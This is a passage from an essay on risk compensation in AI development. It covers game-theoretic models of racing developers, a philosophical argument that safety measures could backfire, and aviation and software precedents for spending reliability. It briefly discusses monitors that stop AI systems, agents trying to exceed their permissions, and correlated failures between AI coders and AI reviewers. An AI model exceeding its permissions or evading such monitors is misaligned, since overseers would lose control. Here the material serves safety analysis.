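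He and colleagues found that, after allowing for each developer's adoption of AI, output rose by only about 10% following management's order to double it. They think the order worked mainly by getting people to start using the tools. Developers couldn't have delivered twice as much code with a tool whose work they constantly had to redo. In Rasmussen's terms, management applied the pressure, and better tools let developers yield to it.

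The same goes for Waymo. Ludwick said the company made its cars drive assertively so that it could expand commercially, but it could hardly have tried this with cars that often crashed. When reliability makes a change possible and competition makes it attractive, it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the change, but we can still ask what would have happened if the AI had not improved.

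A software company could test whether reliability changes how teams work by giving a more reliable model to half its teams, chosen at random, while keeping everyone's targets, budgets and review rules the same. It would first have to measure how often each model's work was correct, which neither He and colleagues nor Demirer and colleagues did directly. If the teams with the more reliable model merged more changes and reviewed a smaller share of them, reliability would be the likely cause. The company would also need to count outages for long enough to see whether those teams had fewer in total or only fewer per change.

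## Can safer AI lead competing developers to take more risk?

A company that builds advanced AI watches its competitors as it decides when a new system is safe enough to release. A safety advance makes any given release less dangerous, but the company may respond by releasing a system it would otherwise have held back, and its rivals may then feel they have to follow.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, worked out when the second effect outweighs the first. They mainly had in mind states competing for military or political advantage, though they note that technology companies face similar pressures. The paper is a preliminary draft that economists still cite as a working paper.

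### Two rivals and a shared disaster

In the model, two rivals gradually learn to use a new technology. In each round, a rival can wait, deploy a less capable version that it understands well, or deploy the most capable version it can build. The most capable version offers a better chance of winning but a greater risk of a disaster that would hurt both rivals. Waiting also has a benefit, because a rival that fully masters the technology can deploy it without risk.

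Each rival loses 1 unit if there is a disaster, nothing if it wins, and between 0 and 1 if the other side wins. Stafford and colleagues call this last loss "enmity", since it depends on how much the rival would hate that outcome.

Suppose two rivals are equally advanced, each one step short of mastering the technology. Stafford and colleagues use the following probabilities for their charts. The safer version wins 45% of the time, causes a disaster 5% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing. The most capable version achieves nothing only 5% of the time, and it gets the first chance to win against a rival using the safer one. After each round without a win or a disaster, each rival has a 25% chance of mastering the technology.

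With enmity at 0.3 and a 25% chance that the most capable version causes a disaster, both rivals can settle on the safer version. Each then expects to lose 0.224 units, and would expect to lose 0.264 if it alone switched. The race then has an 8.7% chance of ending in disaster.

Safety researchers then reduce the danger of the most capable version from 25% to 20%. A rival that switches alone now expects to lose 0.214, slightly less than if it stayed with the safer version. Both therefore switch, and each then expects to lose 0.329. The safety advance has raised the chance of a disaster to 21% and left both rivals worse off.

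| Chance that the most capable version causes a disaster | Total risk with enmity at 0.3 | Total risk with enmity at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| 30% | 8.7% | 31.5% |
| 25% | 8.7% | 26.3% |
| 20% | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 6% | 6.3% | 6.3% |

The rivals use the safer version wherever the total risk is 8.7%, and the most capable one everywhere else. Once they have switched to the most capable version, every further safety advance lowers the total risk, because they have nothing more dangerous to switch to. But researchers would have to reduce the danger to about 8% before the race was as safe as it was at the start.

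When enmity is 0.6, rivals have more to lose and adopt the most capable version once its danger falls below about 34%, compared with 21% for the milder rivals. Reducing the danger from 25% to 20% therefore helps the bitter rivals, who were already using that version, but harms the milder ones by leading them to switch to it. The abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* on its institute's website likewise states that risk compensation weakens or reverses a safety advance when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. Less enmity never makes the race itself more dangerous in this model.

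The offset share doesn't apply to the two milder rivals. Neither was using the version that the researchers improved, so they would have gained nothing even if their use had not changed.

The result depends on Stafford and colleagues' optimistic assumption that rivals always settle on the less dangerous of the possible outcomes. At 25% danger, the milder rivals could instead both use the most capable version, because neither would gain by being the only one to hold back. If they did, their total risk would start at 26.3%, and the safety advance would lower it to 21%. A safety advance can therefore backfire only between rivals who had been holding back. The change would probably be less abrupt in practice, since real developers can choose among many intermediate designs.

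### When lower risk ends restraint

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar conclusion about two companies that choose how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the companies' full speed. Only if a company gets ahead of the safety research do both risk a disaster, which would permanently end their profits. The companies can race at full speed or "pace", which means advancing only as fast as the safety research.

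The simplest version has a constant risk of disaster, *λ*, whenever a company is ahead of the safety research. At full speed, a company's own progress makes its profits grow at a rate *α*, while its rival's progress reduces that growth by *β*. Safety research advances at a fraction *g* of full speed. Profits then grow at *α − β* if both companies race and at *g(α − β)* if both pace, which gives the following cases:

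- If *λ* is less than *(1 − g)(α − β)*, the extra growth from racing outweighs the danger, and the companies can't sustain pacing.
- If *λ* is between *(1 − g)(α − β)* and *(1 − g)α*, the companies may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If *λ* is greater than *(1 − g)α*, racing can't last, because a company would gain by slowing down even if its rival didn't.

Suppose *α* is 40% a year, *β* is 20%, and safety research advances at half of full speed. Racing adds 10 percentage points to annual growth, so the companies can sustain pacing if the risk from getting ahead is 12% a year. While they pace, they face no danger. If engineers then make advanced systems a third less dangerous, so that the risk falls to 8% a year, the companies race and have a 55% chance of a disaster within ten years.

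Faster safety research has the opposite effect. If it advanced at 70% of full speed instead of 50%, racing would add only 6 percentage points to growth, and the companies could pace again even at a risk of 8%. In the model, companies therefore have more reason to race when getting ahead of safety research becomes less dangerous, but not when they can move faster without getting ahead of it.

Restraint also depends on whether rivals can see each other's progress. In a version where companies can hide their progress for a while, pacing is harder to sustain the longer they can hide it, because a company that cheats can build up a lead before its rival responds.

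*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which the danger comes from developing the technology rather than from having it. Two companies each decide when to stop development for good, and the risk disappears once both have stopped. If they can see each other's decisions immediately, they stop at about the point where the danger of going further matches the extra profit.

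Under this rule, a large safety advance can increase the total risk. Suppose each step of progress adds 10% to a company's profits, while the risk of disaster is 1% at the first step, 2% at the second and so on. The companies stop after ten steps, with a total risk of about 39%. If a safety advance halves the risk at every step, they continue for twenty steps, and the total risk rises to about 63%. If they had still stopped after ten, the total risk would have been 22%, so the offset share is about 240%.

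This example resembles the earlier one, in which a driver values each extra kilometre an hour as much as the last. The result is milder if each further advance adds less profit than the one before. For instance, if each doubling of capability added the same percentage to profits, the companies would take just enough extra risk to cancel the safety gain.

### Giving back part of the gain

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a much smaller offset. The paper models three companies during the period from when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use to make AI more capable. Finishing the period early improves a company's chance of winning a large commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all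 three.

Safety knowledge builds up over time, so waiting makes each later stage less dangerous. Gan asks how much an extra month must reduce cumulative hazard, the sum of each month's risk, before a company will accept the delay. If one rule bound all three companies, they would accept it for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points, enough to cover the cost of getting their money later. A racing company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, which triples the figure to 0.75. Moving sooner also improves its chance of winning the prize, which adds another 7.5 points, so it needs a reduction of about 8.3 points.

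Gan then makes safety research more productive and lets the companies adjust:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk of catastrophe if companies kept their old research share | Share of computing power they now spend on capabilities | Risk after they adjust | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
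| Twice | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

The companies keep most of the gain. In the last row, they would offset more of it if they could, but the model reserves 5% of their computing power for safety, and they already use the other 95% for other work.

Companies also speed up when safety research becomes less productive. When its productivity is three quarters of the baseline, they use 95% of their computing power for capabilities and face an 89% risk. They are most willing to wait when safety research is moderately productive, because waiting achieves little if the research is unproductive, and there is less danger left to remove if it is very productive.

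Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios, and adjusted the model so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capabilities, so these percentages aren't forecasts. If the risk is 25% instead, an extra month must remove 1.7 points of danger rather than 8.3.

Gan's model produces a partial offset, while the other models produce reversals, largely because Gan's companies are already racing, like Stafford and colleagues' bitter rivals. A safety advance therefore mostly makes a dangerous race less dangerous. An advance is more likely to backfire when danger is the only thing holding developers back.

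Races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). In Gan's model, halving the advantage of each month's lead reduces the risk from 75% to 49%. Competition can even make companies too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a company may delay its release to learn from its rivals' experiments at no cost to itself.

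### How people behave in a race

Most of these models assume that developers calculate the best response to their rivals, but ordinary people in an experiment didn't respond to risk quite as such calculations suggest. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants and had them choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player forward one and a half steps and paid more right away, but it increased the chance of a setback if that player won or tied the race.

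The chance of a setback grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people facing a 90% maximum would choose more safely than those facing 60%, but they found practically no difference. They also predicted that people's general attitude to risk, measured separately, would affect their choices, but found no significant link.

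If people behave the same at both levels, lowering the maximum risk from 90% to 60% would bring the full benefit. The offset share would then be zero, contrary to what the models of restrained rivals predict. People facing a maximum risk of only 10% chose the unsafe option somewhat more often after the first round, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The researchers then looked for other patterns among the 338 participants. A player's odds of choosing the unsafe option were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. When both players had just chosen safely, those odds were about a quarter lower for each step the player was ahead. The claim that falling behind makes people reckless is based on this second result.

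That claim is fragile. The effect of the lead was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers excluded players' first choices (*p* = 0.113). It also depended on the player's previous choice. After an unsafe choice, the estimates suggest that a lead slightly increased the odds of another. The response to opponents is better supported, since it appeared in every version of the analysis, but the researchers had predicted neither effect.

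The participants' setbacks hurt only themselves, whereas the models concern disasters that hurt everybody. But Stafford and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed their model so that a disaster mainly harms whoever causes it. They also expect falling behind to matter only in some races. In their model, a rival that is far behind gives up, and one that is almost level can be careful and still compete. The danger comes from a rival that hates to lose and is just capable enough to win by cutting corners.

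### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, go further and argue that under certain assumptions safety measures are harmful even without a competitor. They ask us to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now. They apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises:

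1. An AI system will certainly suffer a safety failure at some point. They suggest counting an event as a failure if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we take safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

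If all four premises are true, we shouldn't make AI safer. The philosophers present this as a puzzle and invite readers to find the faulty premise. They exclude measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, which don't make the instruments more dangerous over time.

The first reply, which the philosophers call optimism, is that failure isn't certain because safety may improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment, which limits how reliable it can get. They add that near-perfect safety requires precise control, but causing harm doesn't. They also argue that even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, a brief imbalance could be disastrous.

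The mitigation reply is that we can limit the damage from a failure, as a net would for the climber. The philosophers object that this faces the same obstacles, and that some harm, such as death, is irreversible. But they accept that fixing handles to the rock could be a great idea. The handles would let the climber get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell. Many AI safety measures could work like these handles. For example, a monitor that stops a system when it misbehaves may prevent some failures and cut others short.

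The third reply, holism, is that we should judge the whole outcome, even if the first failure will be worse. We might learn from a serious failure, or the benefits of AI might outweigh the harm. The philosophers illustrate another version with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, a town and a city. If we can save only the village, the first attack will be larger because it will hit the town, but we should obviously still save the village. The philosophers respond that AI is less predictable than this terrorist, and that a good safety record could attract money and bring the final catastrophe sooner. They concede that the overall effect is complicated.

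The argument's first premise is its weakest, and the argument depends on it far more than it appears to. Suppose AI gains one unit of power each year, and a failure does one unit of damage for each unit of power the system has. The chance of a failure is 20% a year without a safety measure and 2% with it. If development continues until something fails, the first failure comes after 5 years on average without the measure and after 50 with it. The measure then makes the expected damage ten times as great, as the philosophers say.

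Now suppose the danger ends after ten years, because people stop making AI more powerful or learn to control it. The measure reduces the chance of any failure from 89% to 18%. If a failure does happen, it comes in year 5.3 on average, compared with year 3.8 without the measure. But the expected damage falls from 3.4 units to 1.0, because there is usually no failure.

Failure isn't certain even if development never ends, as long as safety keeps improving fast enough. If the annual chance of failure started at 20% and halved every year, the chance of ever having a failure would be about 35%. The philosophers' point about fallible people suggests that the annual chance may stop falling at some level. If it never fell below some fixed minimum, a failure would eventually happen. But a minimum of one in 10,000 a year would leave an average of 10,000 years to enjoy the benefits and find a way to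 stop.

A more modest worry is that people may give AI more access and less supervision as it becomes more trustworthy. Even if failure isn't certain, this could offset some or all of the safety gain, much as building behind a levee can offset the protection it provides. But people who adjust their use to the level of safety can also use a system more cautiously when they learn that it is dangerous, whereas the argument that failure is certain assumes they only ever take more risk.

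### What developers said and signed in 2026

Leaders of AI companies have described a situation much like the one in the models. In January 2026, according to *Racing to Ruin*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

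In September, Amodei called for companies to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development.

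These statements fit Fudenberg and Koh's middle case, in which each company would slow down if it could count on the others. They are weak evidence, though, because it is easy to support a slowdown that depends on everybody else. Critics also warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. The statements don't show that safer AI has made anybody speed up. If anything, these leaders asked for restraint because they thought safety was falling behind.

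On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agreed to have internal controls, a team that makes sure those controls work, an independent auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, since a company gains as much as before from getting ahead. If the audits made safety research more productive, companies in the model would cancel 26 to 34% of the benefit by racing faster. If the audits instead led every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. Under a rule that also controlled speed, the same increase would lower the risk to 4%. Gan's model doesn't include the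 audits themselves, so it can't show whether real audits would have either effect.

The best place to look for the reversal that Stafford and colleagues describe is a system that a developer held back because it was too dangerous. If the developer released it after a modest safety improvement and competitors quickly released their own systems, total risk might well have risen. To establish that, researchers would need to know how dangerous the developer thought the system was before and after the improvement, and whether it would have released the system without it. If competitors had already released something equally dangerous, the same improvement would probably have made everyone safer.

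## Can reliability be spent without losing safety?

Airlines have used more reliable engines to fly twin-engine aircraft much further from the nearest airport, and regulators have raised the limit in steps. If one engine fails over an ocean, the crew has to divert to an airport on the other, with no backup until they land. Airlines want permission for long diversions because it allows more direct routes, which save time and fuel.

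### Two engines over the ocean

American regulators have restricted these flights since 1936, when an airline with twin piston-engine aircraft had to show a landing field at least every 100 miles along the route. A 60-minute limit followed in 1953, according to *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The limit rose to 75 minutes for some Caribbean flights in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. The FAA calls such flights ETOPS, or extended operations.

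The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) sets out what airlines and manufacturers had to show at each step. An aircraft and engine combination could qualify for 120 minutes with an in-flight engine shutdown rate of about 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours, and for 180 minutes with a rate of 0.02. Beyond 180 minutes, the FAA (2007) generally requires the worldwide fleet to stay at or below 0.01. The FAA's *Appendix K* normally requires the fleet to accumulate 250,000 engine-hours of service before the first approval. Under the older guidance, each airline also needed a year's experience with the aircraft before flying 120-minute routes, and another year on those before flying 180-minute ones.

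A rough calculation shows how much of the added reliability these steps use up. If the two engines fail independently, *r* is the shutdown rate per engine-hour and *D* is the length of the diversion in hours, then:

*Double failures per flight-hour = 2 × r² × D*

The 2 is there because either engine can fail first. The other must then fail before the aircraft lands. The table assumes the aircraft is always at the greatest permitted distance from an airport.

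| Longest diversion | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Double failures per billion flight-hours | If the diversion limit had not risen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 10 | – |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 240 minutes | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Longer diversions offset about 10% of the safety gain at the first step and 11% at the second. Airlines got much longer routes and kept the rest of the gain because risk is proportional to the length of the diversion but to the square of the shutdown rate. The FAA would have had to allow diversions of twelve and a half hours to use up the whole gain from the first step.

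Engines also became more reliable after the FAA started to require it. Before 1985, the FAA thought 0.02 was the best shutdown rate the industry could achieve, but the rate later fell to 0.01 or lower. The FAA gives much of the credit to its own design and maintenance requirements. Manufacturers had a commercial reason to fix their engines, because their customers could lose a route if the shutdown rate was poor.

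The number of these flights grew from under 1,000 a month in 1985 to over 1,000 a day in 2004. If the shutdown rate halved while diversions became 50% longer, the risk per flight-hour fell to three eighths of its old level, but with thirty times as many flights, the expected number of double failures rose about elevenfold. Still, even if each of those 1,000 daily flights spent five hours at the greatest permitted distance, we would expect only one double failure in about 900 years. Many of the passengers would otherwise have flown on aircraft with three or four engines.

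Real aircraft have lost both engines much more often than that. The FAA describes two airliners that ran out of fuel and landed without power, one in 1983 that had taken on too little fuel and one in 2001 that had a leak the crew didn't know about. It calls both "extremely lucky" to have landed safely. An empty tank stops both engines however reliable they are, so the formula doesn't cover these cases. The FAA responded by requiring an alert that warns the crew while they still have enough fuel to divert.

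A longer diversion also gives a fire in the hold more time to spread, so the FAA requires fire suppression that lasts for the longest permitted diversion. It also requires airlines to plan for a loss of cabin pressure. It calls this approach "preclude and protect", which means preventing diversions and making them safe when they happen anyway. To stop airlines from treating the limit as a target, the FAA tells them to plan for diversions of 180 minutes or less where they can, even if they have permission for more.

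### Shorter limits after an engine problem

In April 2018, the FAA also cut the diversion limit from 330 minutes to 140 for some Boeing 787s already in service with Rolls-Royce engines, as AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018) reports. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), Rolls-Royce had warned that if one engine failed, the other would have to run at high thrust for a long time and could then fail too. The failures would no longer be independent, so squaring the shutdown rate would greatly underestimate the chance of losing both engines.

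The shutdown rate is harder to use for small airlines. In an FAA example, 100 aircraft flying ten hours a day can have seven shutdowns in a year and stay below 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours, while a fleet of ten reaches 0.014 after one. The FAA says it won't withdraw an approval because of a high rate alone. It first asks the airline to investigate, and it may shorten the permitted diversion or revoke the approval if it finds a common cause that the airline hasn't corrected. This is sensible, but it makes the limit for a small fleet depend on inspectors' judgement as well as on the rate.

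The FAA also found a way to approve an aircraft for long ocean routes before it had a service record. For the Boeing 777, it accepted extensive ground and flight tests, along with evidence that the designers had removed faults known from earlier aircraft. This let Boeing sell the 777 for these routes from the start. The FAA relied on engineers to predict what would go wrong, and required Boeing to keep reporting and fixing problems once airlines were flying the aircraft.

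### Halving the distance between aircraft

Regulators have also reduced the minimum vertical distance between aircraft. In 1958 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, set it at 2,000 feet above about 29,000 feet and 1,000 feet below that. Between 1997 and 2011, one region after another reduced it to 1,000 feet for heights up to about 41,000 feet. The change, called reduced vertical separation minimum (RVSM), doubled the number of available flight levels. PARMO's *Safety Seminar* (2026), a presentation by the agency that monitors Pacific airspace, says that most major ocean-crossing airlines recovered the cost of new equipment within a year from fuel savings alone.

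The main technical danger, which PARMO calls an "invisible risk", is that an altimeter can be wrong without anyone on board or on the ground knowing. An altimeter measures air pressure and converts it to a height. If a leak distorts the pressure reading, the pilots, air traffic control and the collision-avoidance system all receive the same wrong height.

ICAO studied the problem from 1982 to 1988 before concluding that the change was feasible. Aircraft had to hold their height automatically and alert the crew if they strayed, and each airline needed specific approval. Monitoring agencies also had to verify that a region would meet its safety target before the change and keep checking afterwards. To find an altimeter's error, they measure the aircraft's true height independently, for example by satellite positioning, and compare it with the true height of its assigned pressure level, which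 they calculate from weather data.

The target is no more than 5 fatal accidents per billion flight-hours from loss of vertical separation, of which technical height-keeping errors may account for 2.5. Collisions are too rare to test this by counting them. By the rule of three used earlier for naval reactors, showing with 95% confidence that the target had been met would require about 600 million flight-hours without an accident. Japanese airspace has about 1.9 million flight-hours a year, so the test would take more than 300 years. The agencies instead count altimeter errors and flights at the wrong height, which are much more common, and use a mathematical model to estimate how often these would lead to a collision.

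ICAO (2026) estimates the risk for Japan in 2025 at 3.21 per billion flight-hours, down from 4.91 in the previous report. Technical errors account for only 0.35 of the 3.21. Nearly nine tenths comes from operational errors, which more accurate altimeters can't prevent. In the Americas, RASG-PA, a regional safety group, attributes more than 75% of large height deviations (at least 300 feet) at the boundaries between control regions to poor coordination between controllers. Malaysia's regulator, CAAM, warned of the same problem in *Elevated Risk of Mid Air Collision at Airspace Boundaries in RVSM Airspace* (2025).

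Monitoring has also found dangerous altimeters. In September 2025, an American agency identified a business jet whose altimeter was off by at least 900 feet, nearly the distance between two levels. Mechanics found failed rubber hoses and repaired them within five days. In about ten years to May 2026, the programme opened 278 such cases in American domestic airspace and closed 251. One aircraft with an error of 350 feet, noticed in May 2024, was still unresolved two years later because the agency couldn't get an answer through the Mexican authorities.

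The estimates are only as good as the reports behind them. MIDRMA, the Middle East's regional monitoring agency, puts the technical risk for 2025 at about 0.09 per billion flight-hours, 28 times below the limit. But its *RVSM Safety Monitoring Report (SMR) 2025* (2026) also says that several countries report large height deviations inadequately. Underreporting makes a country look safer than it is.

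People are already asking how to use the next improvement. *Collision Risk in extended 500 ft RVSM Airspace with geometric altimetry* examines whether satellite-based height measurement would allow a separation of 500 feet, and finds that aircraft could theoretically meet the target by a small margin. The law of stretched systems would predict such a proposal, but it leaves out that somebody has to make the case for it first and that regulators may reject it.

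### A budget for failure

Software companies can make the same trade within a month. A team that promises its service will work 99.9% of the time allows it to fail for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Engineers at Google popularised treating those minutes as an error budget. While some of the budget remains, developers may release new features quickly, even though new releases often cause failures. Once they have used it up, they release only urgent fixes until the service is back within its target.

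Suppose hardware faults and other unavoidable problems use 13 of the team's 43 minutes a month, and each release causes two minutes of failure on average. The team can then make 15 releases a month. If better testing halves the failure time per release, the team can make 30. Users would experience as much failure as before, so the offset share is 100%, but they would get twice as many improvements.

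An error budget works much like the thermostat that Wilde thought drivers had, except that the team gets a reliable signal, which drivers lack. It shows that people can hold failure near a chosen level if they set up the feedback deliberately.

A service can also be too reliable for its users' good. Google's engineers found that one internal service failed so rarely that other teams had written software that couldn't work without it. If the service has had no serious failure for a while, the engineers now switch it off, so that the other teams discover their mistakes during a short, planned outage instead of a long, unexpected one.

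Error budgets suit failures that are small, frequent and easy to repair. Ten minutes of a slow website does about as much harm this week as next week. The loss of every customer's medical records can't sensibly be counted against the same budget, even though it also takes only a few minutes.

### When the regulator said no

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed using better cockpit automation to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that each can rest, and the change could reduce the number needed. European rules require two pilots at the controls of large airliners, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked researchers whether the change could be at least as safe as the current arrangement.

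In June 2025, EASA published its conclusion that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. The main reasons appear in a study for the agency by Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*:

- A pilot who falls ill may not be able to call for help. A simulation study suggested that a colleague notices in about 90 seconds on average, and the available sensors aren't as accurate as a person, especially if the pilot is only partly incapacitated.
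- Someone who has just woken up can think poorly for up to 35 minutes. In an emergency, the pilot who was flying alone may need help sooner.
- Nobody checks the lone pilot's decisions. In one simulator exercise, a pilot chose the wrong diversion airport and corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned.

The study doesn't prove that flying with one pilot in the cruise is dangerous. One of its simulator experiments found no effect of recent sleep on how crews performed after an interrupted rest, though few people took part. The researchers also couldn't estimate how well some planned systems would work, because manufacturers didn't give them details. This uncertainty counted against the proposal because EASA had put the burden of proof on those who wanted to change the rule. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, the engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that it was unsafe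 to fly.

EASA hasn't permanently ruled out reduced-crew operations. It first wants manufacturers to develop the new technology and show its benefits in cockpits with two pilots. Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, reports that the agency had already postponed its decision from 2027. If the technology works, airlines will have several years of extra safety before anybody decides whether to trade it for smaller crews.

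### What the successful cases share

Airlines and software teams used their reliability under similar controls:

| | Limit set beforehand | What people measure | Who can say no | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-engine flights | A shutdown rate for each diversion time | Engine shutdowns over 12 months | Aviation regulators | Shorten the permitted diversion |
| Closer flight levels | 5 fatal accidents per billion flight-hours | Altimeter errors and flights at the wrong height | Aviation regulators | Repair the aircraft or keep it out of the airspace |
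| Error budgets | For example, 43 minutes of failure in 30 days | Minutes of failure | Whoever enforces the release freeze | Stop releases and undo the last one |

None of these controls is enough by itself. NASA also had a limit on debris and records of the damage, but the limit moved because the managers responsible for the schedule decided what counted as an anomaly.

These cases also turned out well, so they have the same weakness as the research on high-reliability organisations. The comparison with NASA makes it plausible that an independent authority matters, but it doesn't show how much.

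The controls closely match the remedies in Rasmussen's 1997 paper. He recommends finding the boundary of safe operation, making it visible to the people who work near it, and giving them a chance to learn how to cope there. Pilots get that chance in simulators, and software teams get it from planned outages. Rasmussen also sees a role for constant counter-pressure from safety campaigns, but he thinks industries that are already very safe will need more specific measures to improve much further.

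He warns against simply demanding a very large margin. People under pressure tend to reduce a margin that seems to serve no purpose, and nobody can predict where they will do it. Operating close to a known boundary may therefore be safer than requiring a large distance from an unknown one. This is a reasonable argument for the shutdown rates and error budgets above, but it holds only if people know where the boundary is. He acknowledges this when he writes that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel".

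### Which conditions does AI meet?

AI developers meet these conditions far better for ordinary mistakes than for disasters. A company that uses a coding agent can count how many of the agent's changes fail, set a limit on failures and undo a bad change within minutes, so it could already run an error budget for the agent. For an accident that harms thousands of people, there is no agreed limit, there are few comparable failures to count, and the damage often can't be reversed.

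Companies could grant agents autonomy in stages, as the FAA did with diversion times. An agent might need approval for every payment until it had handled 3,000 in a row without a serious error, which would show with 95% confidence that its rate of serious errors was below about one in 1,000. It could then make small payments without approval. A new model would have to qualify again, as an aircraft with a new engine does.

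Today, users mostly decide for themselves how much to trust an agent. For example, they can turn off Claude Code's approval requests without first having to show a measured error rate for the agent.

Limits on the damage one action can do are already common in software. A company can cap an agent's spending, give it copies of files instead of the originals, or block its internet access. Such limits help even if nobody knows how often the agent fails. But they need to apply to all agents together. If a company runs 10,000 agents that can each spend $100, one shared fault could cost it a million dollars. The company can also loosen most of these limits when they get in the way.

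Some AI developers are already required by law to report incidents. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. These laws could eventually provide the kind of record that aviation regulators rely on. But they cover serious events, while the airspace agencies learn mostly from errors that hurt nobody, and even those agencies struggle to get every country to report.

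Before training a powerful model, a developer could also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The researchers who assessed flying with one pilot in effect tried to make such a case but couldn't complete it. Neither the EU law nor the California law requires a regulator to accept a safety case before training starts, so developers who write one voluntarily decide for themselves whether it is good enough.

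Outside evaluators working at a laboratory could check such a case against the developer's unpublished evidence, including failures during training and internal use. An independent auditor under the voluntary White House accord might make the limit of safe operation easier to see, but the company could still cross it. EASA's researchers also lacked information from manufacturers, but nobody could introduce the new way of flying without EASA's permission.

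Whether a developer can undo a model's release depends on how people get access to the model. If customers use it through the developer's own computers, the developer can withdraw or restrict it, much as the FAA did with the Boeing 787s. If anybody can download the model, nobody can recall every copy, so a developer might require much stronger evidence before releasing it that way.

### Disasters don't fit in a budget

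A measured budget works when each failure uses a small part of it and leaves time to react. It does not work if a single failure could cause more harm than society is willing to accept in a century, because the first such failure would exceed the whole budget. Stopping releases afterwards could only prevent another disaster.

Rare failures are also hard to measure in advance. A popular AI system might quickly complete 30 million tasks without a disaster, which is about how many disaster-free flights an airline industry would need to show that the risk per flight is below one in ten million. But the evidence would apply only to similar tasks, and the models, their tools and the work people give them keep changing. Thirty million answers to ordinary questions provide little evidence about the safety of an agent that has just gained access to a power grid, or one that somebody is trying to attack.

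Correlated failures make a system look safer than it is. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake in 2% of its code changes, and a second AI system reviews them and misses one mistake in ten. If the misses are independent of the kind of mistake, 0.2% of changes contain an uncaught mistake. Now suppose the reviewer uses the same underlying model and misses half of the mistakes because it would make them too. Then at least 1% of changes contain an uncaught mistake, five times as many. A company using the two systems would discover this only by testing them together, just as reliable figures for each engine would not have revealed the danger from a shared fuel leak.

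Aviation regulators partly avoid these problems by counting the errors that come before an accident. AI developers could similarly count how often agents try to exceed their permissions, or how often a monitor stops a harmful action. They would still need to know how many such events to expect for each disaster. Engineers can estimate this for aircraft from the size of the altimeter errors, the number of flights and the distance between flight levels. Nobody has a comparably tested model of how an AI system's small failures lead to a catastrophe, so a developer that sees half as many small failures can't tell whether the risk of catastrophe has also halved.
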